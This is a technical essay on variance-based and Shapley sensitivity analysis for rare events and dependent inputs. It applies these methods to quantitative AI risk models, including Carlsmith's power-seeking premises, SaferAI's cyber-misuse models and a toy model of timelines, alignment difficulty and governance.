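The ideal g is the input distribution restricted to the cases where the event happens. With that g, the variance of the estimate in step 4 is at most p²/N for N repetitions. When the event depends only on the inputs in u, plain pick-freeze has a variance of at least p(1 − p)/N. For p = 0.001, this lower bound is about 1,000 times as large as p²/N. Analysts can't use the ideal g because writing it down requires knowing p, so they fit a normal distribution or a mixture of normals to the events found so far, which reduces the variance by less.

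The analyst usually has such a sample already from estimating p. A second version by Demange-Chryst and colleagues reuses it with nearest neighbours and needs no further model runs. They tested it on a cantilever beam that bends too far with probability 0.015 and has six inputs, three of them correlated. From 20,000 runs, importance sampling ranked all the inputs correctly, while the plain estimator swapped the two cross-section dimensions, whose true effects are 0.28 and 0.25. Some estimates were still biased because neighbours are imperfect matches. Importance sampling seemed to reduce this bias, probably because it places many more rows in the region where the event happens. Shares do not always even out, as one of the two forces on the beam has an effect of only 0.001.

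### More than ten inputs

Nearest neighbours become less useful as the number of inputs grows. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, published a method in June 2026 that avoids them. It needs an estimate of p and a sample of input values that led to the event. By Bayes' theorem,

c(u) = p/(1 − p) · (E[f_u|event / f_u] − 1)

where f_u is the ordinary density of the inputs in u, f_u|event is their density among events, and the average runs over events. A set of inputs has a high worth if its values during events are unusual otherwise.

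The two-condition example agrees with the formula when probabilities replace densities. A is present in every catastrophe but has probability 0.1 overall, so its ratio is 10 and c(A) = (0.05/0.95)·9 = 0.474. For B the ratio is 2 and c(B) = 0.053.

Monteiro and colleagues split the sample in half, fit f_u|event to one half and average the ratio over the other. They repeat this for d − 1 sets in each of M random orders. For the error, they reshuffle the split several times and record the range r of an input's estimated gains over all reshuffles and orders. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its mean, then gives a margin of

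ε = r·√(ln(2/δ)/(2M))

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 orders and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136·r. If the gains range over 0.5, that is about 7 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point would take about 4,600 orders.

Monteiro and colleagues point out that the margin surrounds the estimator's average, not the true effect. If the fitted density is systematically wrong, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true effect. The inequality also requires independent gains within known limits, but the method estimates those limits from the same data.

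The first test used a linear model with 30 correlated normal inputs, an event probability of about 0.001 and 5,000 events. With 100 orders of the inputs, a mixture of five normal distributions gave the most precise estimates overall and took 1 hour 26 minutes on a desktop computer. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each data point, took 56 minutes but gave very wide intervals. Normalizing flows, which are neural networks that represent densities, took over 26 hours and estimated the largest effects poorly. At the mixture's speed, 4,600 orders would take nearly three days, not counting any runs of the model.

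The second test was a forest-fire model with ten inputs, in which wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel have a correlation of −0.8. The event was a fire spreading faster than 60 centimetres per second, which has a probability of around 10⁻⁴. With 5,400 events and 200 orders, the three density estimators gave similar effects, but these differed from the reference values from a much larger simulation. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that all three densities were wrong in a similar way, or that the 200 orders, which all three used, were a poor sample. Agreement between density estimators is therefore weak evidence that the effects are right. Plain sampling would also need about 54 million runs to produce 5,400 events at this probability, so a slow model needs a rare-event method first.

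Adaptive importance sampling, one such method, raises the threshold in steps and fits a new g at each step. Monteiro and colleagues compute the effects along the way. In a test function with 20 independent inputs, X13, which enters through the term 5·X13, dominates the first steps but has no influence by the last ones, while X3 and X4, which enter through the product 5·X3·X4, become steadily more important. Each step's effects describe only the move from one threshold to the next, but the pattern shows why it is risky to infer the causes of extreme outcomes from those of moderately bad ones.

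*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) also works from a single sample of events. It uses the cyclic orders of Mara, Tarantola and Annoni, so it does not divide the variance into shares.

### When the output is itself a probability

Often no model simulates the event, and the analyst multiplies estimated probabilities instead, as in many AI risk models. Let a be the probability of A and b the probability of B given A, and suppose experts are unsure of both:

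- a is 0.05 or 0.15, with equal chances.
- b is 0.55 with a chance of 0.9 and 0.05 with a chance of 0.1, independently of a.

The risk P = a·b has a mean of 0.05, as before, but its variance is only 0.0009. The variance of the event is 0.0475, which by the law of total variance is the variance of P plus the average of P(1 − P). Learning a and b exactly would therefore remove less than 2% of the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens. Shapley effects for P divide only the 0.0009, while target Shapley effects for the event divide the full 0.0475.

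The ranking for P also depends on the scale on which P is expressed. The analyst could study P, its logarithm, or its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), or do the same with the probability of safety, 1 − P.

| Scale | Output P: a | Output P: b | Output 1 − P: a | Output 1 − P: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Logarithm | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Log-odds | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

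On the raw scale, a and b each shift the expected risk by 0.05 between their two values, but b contributes less variance because it takes its low value only one time in ten. On the log scale, a changes the risk by a factor of 3 and b by a factor of 11, a large enough difference to rank b first despite the rarity of its low value. For a small risk, the log-odds and the logarithm are nearly equal. The probability of safety is close to one, where the logarithm is nearly linear in the probability, so taking its logarithm ranks a first again.

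An invertible transformation of an input never causes such a reversal, and *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) proves the same for its own family of measures. Transforming the output, however, changes which differences count as large. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that Sobol' indices are invariant only under affine transformations, which rescale or shift the output, and the same is true of Shapley effects. Its proposed index compares whole distributions instead of variances and has the same value on all three scales.

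The scale should depend on how the estimate will be used. If the expected harm is proportional to the risk, the raw scale is appropriate. On that scale, the expected reduction in variance from learning an input also equals the expected improvement in the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the 0-or-1 outcome. The log scale suits questions about orders of magnitude, but it is sensitive to differences between values near zero that experts can hardly tell apart. Changing the low value of b from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise b's share from 0.28 to 0.32 on the raw scale and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the log scale. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the log and log-odds scales unusable.

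## How do AI risk models handle factors that share a driver?

In the two-step risk P = a·b, a was the probability of A, b was the probability of B given A, and the experts' uncertainty about a was independent of their uncertainty about b. Real estimates are seldom independent in this way. Someone building an AI risk model might ask an expert when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), and how well institutions will cope. The expert's view of how advanced AI will come about can shape all three answers, so it is a common driver of them.

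Dependence can enter such a model in two places. A and B are events, and the conditional probability b already accounts for any dependence between them. But a and b are also estimates that may be wrong, and their errors can be correlated. The average risk is then

E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The effect of correlated errors grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If the six values are independent, the average risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If a common driver makes them all 0.4 or all 0.8, the average risk is (0.4⁶ + 0.8⁶)/2, or 13.3%.

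### Do short timelines go with hard alignment?

An expert's timeline is their estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. There are reasonable arguments that short timelines correlate with hard alignment, and also that they correlate with easy alignment.

The simplest argument for the first view is that a short timeline leaves fewer years for alignment research. Rapid progress may also come with intense competition, and developers are then tempted to deploy systems they don't yet understand. If progress is fast because AI is doing the research, systems may become too capable for the methods used to supervise them. The slow routes to advanced AI may also be safer. Copying a human brain in software would probably take a long time, but the result might have human values from the start.

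On the other view, AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, which researchers can already study. AI that arrives in 2060 may use methods nobody has thought of, so today's safety work may not carry over. If alignment is hard, that could also delay useful advanced AI, because developers can't get much value out of systems that don't do what they intend.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. "Difficulty" can mean how much work alignment requires, or the chance that nobody has solved it when advanced AI arrives. The argument from lost research time applies only to the second meaning, since a shorter deadline doesn't change the amount of work. If an analyst doesn't specify the meaning, two experts who agree about everything else may give correlations of opposite sign.

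Experts' answers can also be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A generally pessimistic expert may choose the worse end of every range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. An expert who has that failure in mind throughout an interview may raise several estimates because of it. A sensitivity analysis can't distinguish these correlations from ones that reflect how the world works.

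### Chains of conditional probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true: advanced AI becomes feasible, there are strong incentives to build it, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control, and the outcome is an existential catastrophe. The product of these probabilities was about 5% when he first published the report, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

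The product rule is exact however strongly the premises depend on one another, so a shared driver doesn't distort the final estimate if the conditional probabilities are right. But the chain of probabilities contains little information about the driver. The alignment premise has a single probability, which covers arrival in 2030 as well as arrival in 2069. If Carlsmith thought alignment was harder in the first case, his probability would be an average over both, and nobody could recover from it how the risk depends on timelines.

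Carlsmith also discusses the worry that chains of this kind invite bias. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the total. This reluctance is a shared driver of error in the estimates. If it lowers each of six probabilities by 5%, their product falls by 26%. The total is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

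Other methods use shorter chains. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if it is misused. The paper also discusses quantified safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Simple ways of combining the claims in a safety case often assume that the claims are independent.

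The effect of assuming independence depends on how the claims combine. Suppose a system is safe only if ten claims are all true, and each has a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 90.4%. With any other dependence, it is between 90% and 99%, so assuming independence overstates the system's safety by at most 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose that any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent harm, and each fails with probability 10%. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher.

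*What are the odds?* (2025) raises this problem for a model of existential risk from AI with four layers of safety. If two of the layers cannot exist without the other two, the model may in effect have only two layers. If each layer has a 30% chance of failing independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8% with four layers and 9% with two.

A common driver has a similar effect even when all four layers exist. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each layer fails with probability 0.1 if they are competent and 0.5 if they are not. Each layer still fails 30% of the time overall, but all four fail together 3.1% of the time, almost four times as often as they would if they failed independently.

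### Models that draw their inputs at random

AI risk models that chain point estimates together have no output variance to divide among the inputs. Simulation models draw each input from a distribution, so their output varies, and they need some rule for drawing several inputs together.

The simplest approach is to draw the factors independently. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that some FAIR-style models do this or assume only weak correlation. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimates the cost of cyberattacks from the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. These inputs can easily share a driver. For instance, a rich company may attract more attacks and lose more in each one. If frequency and loss are lognormal, each with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, a correlation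 of 0.5 between their logarithms raises the expected loss by 65% compared with independent draws.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Coefficient Giving publishes, allows for correlated inputs. It simulates how quickly AI could go from having a large economic impact to being able to do all cognitive work. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the code and ran the simulations. The code treats the low, central and high values of each input as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. It also includes an editable table of rank correlations between groups of inputs.

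The model's structure creates further dependence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the model's two central quantities, which are the computing power needed to train AI that can do every task and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks. Both are measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

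A simplified version shows how one driver can link timelines to takeoff. Let effective compute grow by a factor of 10^g each year. Full automation needs R more factors of ten, and the gap between 20% and 100% is G factors of ten. Full automation then arrives after R/g years, and takeoff lasts G/g years. With R = 8 and G = 3:

| Growth g | Years to full automation | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
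| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 6 |

Faster growth shortens both the timeline and the takeoff. A separate risk model that drew the two independently would sometimes combine an 8-year timeline with a 6-year takeoff, which neither growth rate produces. An analyst can avoid this correlation by using g, R and G as the inputs and calculating the timeline and takeoff length from them, although these three inputs may not be independent either. For instance, G cannot be larger than R while AI can do less than 20% of tasks.

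### A benchmark score as the common driver

The research organisation SaferAI builds dependence into its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Expected annual damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The success probability is a product over the steps of the attack.

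Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities and each quantity's probability distribution depends only on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. For every step, experts estimate the probability of success given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker's AI has a particular score on a benchmark. The benchmark is either Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, or BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues note that conditioning on the score helps capture the dependence between steps, since better AI makes many steps easier at once.

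However, the score creates correlation in the simulated sample only if it varies. The reported results cover AI at the level of the best systems of the time and AI that can solve every benchmark task, and the scores are constant within each case. An analyst who wanted to include uncertainty about future capabilities would need a distribution in which scores on the two benchmarks are correlated, because an AI that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

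Some dependence remains outside the network:

- **Quality of success.** Each step either succeeds or fails, so the network can't represent an attacker who gets in but leaves traces that make later steps harder.
- **Alternative techniques.** When either of two techniques is enough for a step, the model assumes that they succeed independently. If each works half the time, the step succeeds 75% of the time. If both rely on the same weakness and always succeed or fail together, it succeeds only 50% of the time.
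- **Several benchmarks.** Each input depends on one benchmark only. Adding more would multiply the number of estimates, and Murray and colleagues suggest hidden common variables as a possible solution.

They also point out that their chain is enough to calculate the overall chance of success but not the probability of one step given another. This matters for target Shapley effects, which require the chance of success given any subset of the steps. In the earlier two-condition example, preventing B whenever A was absent halved A's share. The share therefore depends on how often B happens without A, which a chain of conditional probabilities doesn't specify.

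The table compares how the models treat dependence between steps with how they treat dependence between uncertain inputs.

| Model | Steps | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Each conditional on the earlier ones | Point estimates |
| Some FAIR-style models | Not modelled separately | Independent or weakly correlated |
| Davidson's takeoff model | No chain of steps | Rank correlations between groups |
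| SaferAI's cyber models | Each conditional on the previous step and a benchmark score | One expert's estimates at a time |

### Shapley values without variance

Murray and colleagues also use Shapley's rule, but to divide the increase in risk that AI causes among the model's inputs. They define the worth of a set of inputs as the logarithm of the risk when those inputs have their average values with AI and the others keep their average values without it.

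On the log scale a product becomes a sum, so each input adds the same amount whatever order the inputs are changed in. Its Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio of its two averages. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, multiplies the attempts per attacker by 1.5 and the success probability by 1.2, and leaves the damage unchanged. The logarithms are 0.69, 0.41, 0.18 and 0, which give shares of 54%, 32%, 14% and 0%.

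These values divide up a change between two averages, so they don't depend on the spread of an input or its correlation with the others, as Shapley effects do. A well-understood input can have a large share because AI changes it a lot, and a very uncertain input has no share if its average stays the same. The values can also be negative, so Murray and colleagues divide each one by the sum of the absolute values.

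For uncertainty, they use a different measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of the total risk with its distribution once one input is known. Delta does not divide the uncertainty into shares.

### Getting dependence out of experts

Asking experts how inputs depend on each other adds to an already heavy workload. In the SaferAI study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the ten inputs of one model at five levels of AI capability. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, each with a best guess, a range, a confidence level and a rationale, and there were two rounds. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, so asking for a correlation for every pair would nearly double the number of questions, even if the correlations didn't change with capability.

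Another approach is to ask conditional questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and obtained 75 forecasting questions whose answers would change the participants' views of AI risk. They describe the trees as simplified Bayesian networks. They also asked how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

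The first-order index is one way to measure this. Suppose an expert gives an event a probability of 30%, and puts the risk of extinction at 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The average risk is 4.4%, so the variance of the yes-or-no extinction outcome is 0.042. Learning whether the event happens removes 0.3·0.7·(0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0013 of that variance on average, or about 3%. If a second question has the same driver, its answer will remove less variance once the first is known, so the tree needs an estimate for the second question given each answer to the first.

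For numerical inputs, an analyst can ask a question about medians. The expert first gives a median for each of two inputs, and then the probability q that the true values are either both above their medians or both below. With a Gaussian copula, the correlation between the inputs' normal scores is

ρ = sin(π·(q − 0.5))

An answer of 0.65 gives a correlation of 0.45. The question is easy to understand, but the result is imprecise. An answer of 0.55 would give a correlation of 0.16, and 0.75 would give 0.71. Few people can reliably tell a probability of 55% from one of 65%, so the analyst should try a range of correlations.

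The Iman-Conover method imposes a chosen rank correlation on samples that already exist. The analyst draws the same number of values for each input, independently. A second set of draws, usually from a correlated normal distribution, then serves as a template, and the analyst reorders each input's values until their ranks match the template. For example:

| Template ranks | Years until arrival | Difficulty (0 to 10) |
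|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 4, 3 | 22 | 5 |
| 5, 5 | 40 | 9 |

The rank correlation is now 0.8, and each column still contains exactly the values the analyst drew. With a normal template, the samples approximately follow a Gaussian copula, from which the analyst can also generate the conditional draws that most Shapley estimators need.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists copulas as a flexible tool for AI risk estimation and recommends Bayesian networks for causal and probabilistic dependence. Jackson and colleagues also consider Bayesian networks good at representing such dependence, but caution that large ones are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated values for them. The number of values also grows quickly. For example, a yes-or-no quantity that depends on five other yes-or-no quantities needs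 32 probabilities.

### Writing the driver down

A model can also include the common driver as a separate input. Each of the other inputs gets a loading, which is the correlation between its normal score and the driver. If the inputs have no other connection, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Ten inputs then need ten loadings instead of 45 correlations, and the resulting correlation matrix is always valid.

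The arguments about timelines and alignment suggest at least two drivers. Let the first be how far current methods will go. If they go far, advanced AI arrives sooner and is more familiar, so suppose that the years until arrival have a loading of −0.7 and difficulty has one of −0.5. The second driver is the intensity of competition, which also brings AI sooner but makes alignment harder, so the loadings are −0.6 and +0.6. With independent drivers, the correlation between years and difficulty is

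(−0.7)·(−0.5) + (−0.6)·(0.6) = 0.35 − 0.36 = −0.01

An expert with these beliefs would correctly say that timelines and difficulty are almost uncorrelated, and an analyst would then probably draw them independently. But for anyone who learned how far current methods will go, the correlation would be −0.58, because only the effect of competition would remain, and a single number can't represent both correlations.

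A single driver also can't produce every pattern of correlations. For three inputs, the product of the three correlations equals the square of the product of the loadings, so it is never negative. If an expert believes that all three pairs are negatively correlated, the model needs a second driver or a direct link between two of the inputs.

A driver of AI risk that is listed as an explicit input would also have a positive Shapley effect, even if the risk formula did not contain it, as with the flood parameters in Hirono and Goda's model. Part of that effect would be taken from the shares of the inputs it influences. If the driver is only a device for generating correlated samples, and not worth learning about in its own right, the analyst can leave it off the list of inputs and average over it.

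### Pooling experts who disagree

Most AI risk models combine the estimates of several people, and this creates correlation of its own. The law of total covariance separates the two sources:

Cov(X1, X2) = average covariance within one expert's beliefs + covariance between the experts' averages

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose one expert expects advanced AI in 12 years and rates alignment difficulty at 7 out of 10, while a second expects it in 32 years and rates difficulty at 4. Both have standard deviations of 5 years and 1 point, and both associate later arrival with harder alignment, with a correlation of 0.4. The covariance within each expert's beliefs is 0.4·5·1 = 2. The covariance between their averages is −15, because the expert with the shorter timeline gives the higher rating. The total is −13, so the pooled sample has a correlation of about −0.64 even though both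 experts believe the correlation is positive.

In each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and take all the inputs from that expert's distributions, so the pooled result is a mixture of the experts' separate views. Picking a new expert for every input would remove the correlation that comes from using the same expert for all of them. If one expert gives every step in the six-step chain a probability of 0.4 and another gives 0.8, using one expert per run gives an average risk of 13.3%, while picking a new expert for each step gives 4.7%.

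Whether to keep each expert's answers together or mix them depends on why the experts disagree. If they have rival pictures of how AI will develop, evidence that one is wrong about the first step also counts against that expert's other answers, so it makes sense to keep them together. If the experts made unrelated mistakes, mixing answers makes more sense. Most disagreements are probably somewhere in between. An analyst could use one expert for the whole chain in half of the runs and mix experts in the other half, which would give 9% here, but the choice of one half would be hard to justify.

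For most of their attack models, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, created by giving a language model five different personas. The simulated estimates varied less than the human ones, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too alike. If so, the covariance between experts, and any correlation it adds, would be smaller than with real experts.

Drawing all the probabilities from one expert at a time can make Shapley effects uninformative. Suppose the first expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives a risk of 0.20 or 0.48. Learning either probability reveals which expert was drawn, and so the risk. Each step therefore has a Shapley effect of 0.5, although the experts disagree much more about the first step. If the estimates had ranges around them, learning one value would no longer identify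 the expert with certainty, and the two effects could differ.

A better analysis reports the experts' disagreement separately. By the law of total variance, the output variance is the variance of the experts' average outputs plus the average of the output variances under each expert's distribution. The analyst can attribute the first part to the choice of expert and divide the second among the inputs, using Shapley effects calculated for each expert and weighted by that expert's variance. The shares still add up to one. This is the asymmetric Shapley rule of Frye and colleagues, with the expert always first in the order.

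To find out which inputs explain two experts' disagreement about the risk, an analyst can compare their estimates using the log-scale attribution that SaferAI applies in its cyber models to a world with and without AI. In the two-step example, the first step contributes ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to the gap between the experts and the second contributes ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, so the first accounts for 79% of their disagreement.

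## How does correlation change the ranking of timelines and alignment difficulty?

An analyst who cannot settle how timelines and alignment difficulty are related can still calculate how much the answer matters. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate, and its coefficients come from no data:

log-odds of catastrophe = D + 0.5·S + 0.7·G

D is alignment difficulty, S is the shortness of timelines (higher when advanced AI arrives sooner) and G is the weakness of governance. All three are standard normal. A one-standard-deviation increase in D multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 2.7, in S by 1.6 and in G by 2.0. The model omits the constant that would set the typical risk, because it doesn't affect the variance. G is independent of the other two. D and S have correlation ρ, which is positive if short timelines go with hard alignment. There are reasonable arguments for either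 sign, so the analyst has to try both.

### The shares at different correlations

The output variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.49 + 2·0.5·ρ = 1.74 + ρ. Iooss and Prieur solve the general case of a linear model with one independent normal input and two correlated ones. With the coefficients above, their formulas divide the variance as follows:

- D gets 1 + ρ/2 − 3ρ²/8.
- S gets 0.25 + ρ/2 + 3ρ²/8.
- G gets 0.49.

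As in the two-input formula, the last term moves some variance from D, the more influential of the two, to S. At ρ = 0.6, D gets 1 + 0.3 − 0.135 = 1.165 and S gets 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.135 = 0.685. Dividing by the output variance of 2.34 gives Shapley effects of 0.498 for D, 0.293 for S and 0.209 for G.

| Correlation of D and S | Output variance | D | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.84 | 0.293 | 0.124 | 0.583 |
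| −0.6 | 1.14 | 0.496 | 0.075 | 0.430 |
| −0.3 | 1.44 | 0.567 | 0.093 | 0.340 |
| 0 | 1.74 | 0.575 | 0.144 | 0.282 |
| 0.3 | 2.04 | 0.547 | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| 0.6 | 2.34 | 0.498 | 0.293 | 0.209 |
| 0.9 | 2.64 | 0.434 | 0.380 | 0.186 |

With uncorrelated inputs, governance ranks second and timelines a distant third. At a correlation of 0.6, timelines rank second and governance third. At −0.6, governance has a share almost six times that of timelines and is close behind difficulty.

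Governance (G) contributes 0.49 units of variance in every row, so its share changes only because the total variance does. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (Broto, Bachoc and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any model that is a sum of functions of independent groups of inputs, an input's Shapley effect is its group's share of the variance multiplied by the input's effect within the group. For an input that is alone in its group, as G is here, the Shapley effect equals the first-order index. A standard deviation of G doubles the odds in every row, so the table does not show that governance matters less when short timelines go with hard alignment.

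Timelines (S) overtake governance (G) for second place when the correlation between S and alignment difficulty (D) reaches about 0.37. If an expert gives D and S a 60% chance of falling on the same side of their medians, the correlation is 0.31 and governance ranks second. At 65%, the correlation is 0.45 and timelines rank second. Nobody knows the correlation precisely enough to say which of the two ranks second.

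First place is more stable. G overtakes D only if the correlation is below about −0.68. D and S never change places, because the gap between them is 0.75·(1 − ρ²) units of variance, which is positive unless the correlation is perfect.

Drawing the correlation at random does not solve the problem. Suppose each simulation run sets ρ to 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability. Learning D then gives no information about the average value of S, because the two cases cancel out. The Shapley effects are exactly those for uncorrelated inputs, which are 0.575 for alignment difficulty, 0.144 for timelines and 0.282 for governance. The analyst would report that governance has about twice the share of timelines, when in one case timelines rank higher and in the other governance has nearly six times their share.

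### Other measures at a correlation of 0.6

If the analyst learns D, the best forecast of S is 0.6·D, so the forecast of the log-odds is 1.3·D, which has variance 1.69. If the analyst learns S instead, the forecast of the log-odds is 1.1·S, which has variance 1.21. These variances are the numerators of the first-order indices. The numerators of the total indices are the variances that remain once the other input is known, which are 0.64 for D and 0.16 for 0.5·S.

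| Measure | D | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.722 | 0.517 | 0.209 |
| Total index | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.209 |
| Shapley effect | 0.498 | 0.293 | 0.209 |
| PME | 0.632 | 0.158 | 0.209 |
| Shapley effect for the odds | 0.513 | 0.223 | 0.264 |

First-order indices and Shapley effects rank the inputs D, S, G, but total indices rank them D, G, S. S overtakes G at a correlation of 0.2 under first-order indices and 0.37 under Shapley effects, but never does under total indices or PME.

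The two Sobol' rankings are compatible when used to choose research. If there is money for one study, it should be on difficulty, with timelines as the second choice. If there is money for two, they should be on difficulty and governance, which together explain 93% of the variance. Difficulty and timelines explain 79%, because timelines add little once difficulty is known. The Shapley ranking of difficulty, timelines, governance would suggest difficulty and timelines, the worse pair.

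*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), a study of radiation doses from CT scans, recommends using proportional marginal effects (PME) alongside Shapley effects to increase confidence in a ranking. Here both measures rank difficulty first but order the other two inputs differently, because the Shapley effect of S includes much of what S shares with D.

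If the coefficient of S were zero and the correlation were still 0.6, S would have a Shapley effect of 0.121 and a PME of zero. Herin and colleagues associate this pattern with exogenous inputs. So a sizeable Shapley effect for timelines is not evidence that earlier arrival makes a catastrophe more likely.

The last row of the table uses the odds as the output in place of the log-odds. The reasoning that Owen and Prieur apply to an exponential function of two normal inputs also works for three. If a set of inputs explains v units of the log-odds variance V, its worth for the odds is

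(e^v − 1) / (e^V − 1)

Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, so G now interacts with the other two inputs, and its Shapley effect includes a share of the variance from those interactions. This moves G back above S, which overtakes it on this scale only at a correlation of about 0.8. If the risk is small over the whole range of inputs, the odds nearly equal the probability, so analyzing the probability directly would give a similar result.

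### Adding the common driver to the list

Suppose the correlation of 0.6 comes from a common driver Z, such as the intensity of competition between developers. Z is standard normal and has a loading of √0.6, or 0.775, on both inputs:

- D = √0.6·Z + √0.4·(remainder of D)
- S = √0.6·Z + √0.4·(remainder of S)

The remainders are independent standard normal variables. D, S and G have the same joint distribution as before, and so does the output. The only difference is whether the analyst lists Z as an input.

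If Z is added as an input alongside D and S, the three can become known in six orders. G always adds 0.49, wherever it comes in the order. Z alone explains (1.5·√0.6)² = 1.35 units. Once Z and D are known, S adds only its remainder, 0.25·0.4 = 0.1 units, and once Z and S are known, D adds only its remainder, 0.4 units.

| Order | Gain of D | Gain of S | Gain of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, D, S | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
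| Z, S, D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| D, Z, S | 1.69 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| D, S, Z | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0 |
| S, Z, D | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.24 |
| S, D, Z | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Dividing by 2.34 gives Shapley effects of 0.372 for D, 0.214 for Z, 0.209 for G and 0.205 for S. Z's share comes from D (0.126) and S (0.088). Timelines (S) fall from second place to last, although the last three inputs are so close that their order means little. The ranking changed because the analyst added an existing cause to the model, without learning anything new about AI.

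Z receives 21% of the variance although it adds nothing once D and S are known. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, show the same pattern in a chain where X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 influences the output directly. X1 and X2 are redundant once X3 is known, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X3. To choose which variables to keep, Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum. In the table above, the minimum is 0.40 for D, 0.10 for S and 0 for Z, so Z would be dropped. The minima don't add up to the variance, so they can't replace the Shapley effects as shares of it. PME values can serve as shares because they sum to the variance, and they give Z zero while leaving D, S and G at the values they had before Z was added.

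A duplicate input can cause similar shifts. Suppose the analyst lists alignment difficulty twice, perhaps because a survey asked about it in two ways and every answer matched. Each copy of D then gets 0.286, and the share of S falls from 0.293 to 0.218 because S adds less whenever either copy comes before it. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same effect for a measure that applies Shapley's rule to entropy instead of variance. When the first variable is duplicated, the weight on what the second variable adds after the first rises from one half to two thirds.

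### Replacing the inputs with the driver and the remainders

The analyst can also take D and S off the list and use Z, the two remainders and G instead. These four inputs are independent and the log-odds is a sum of them, so each one's first-order index, total index and Shapley effect are the same:

| Input | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 1.35 | 0.577 |
| Remainder of D | 0.40 | 0.171 |
| Remainder of S | 0.10 | 0.043 |
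| G | 0.49 | 0.209 |

Governance now ranks second, ahead of difficulty. This is consistent with the earlier result that difficulty ranks first, because "difficulty" here means only the part of alignment difficulty that the intensity of competition does not predict.

These shares are the gains in the first two rows of the table of orders, where Z comes first. Replacing the inputs therefore amounts to using only those orders. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque find a similar link between transformed inputs and orders in linear models with three normal inputs.

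It also gives the same result as the asymmetric rule of Frye and colleagues with the root cause first. For explanations of single predictions, *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that when all the other inputs depend only on one root cause, their asymmetric shares can be found with an ordinary Shapley calculation for independent inputs. In this model, the remainders vanish as the loadings approach one, and Z then accounts for everything that D and S contributed. With the opposite rule, which puts immediate causes first, Z gets a share of zero, and D and S keep the 0.498 and 0.293 they had when Z was not included as an input.

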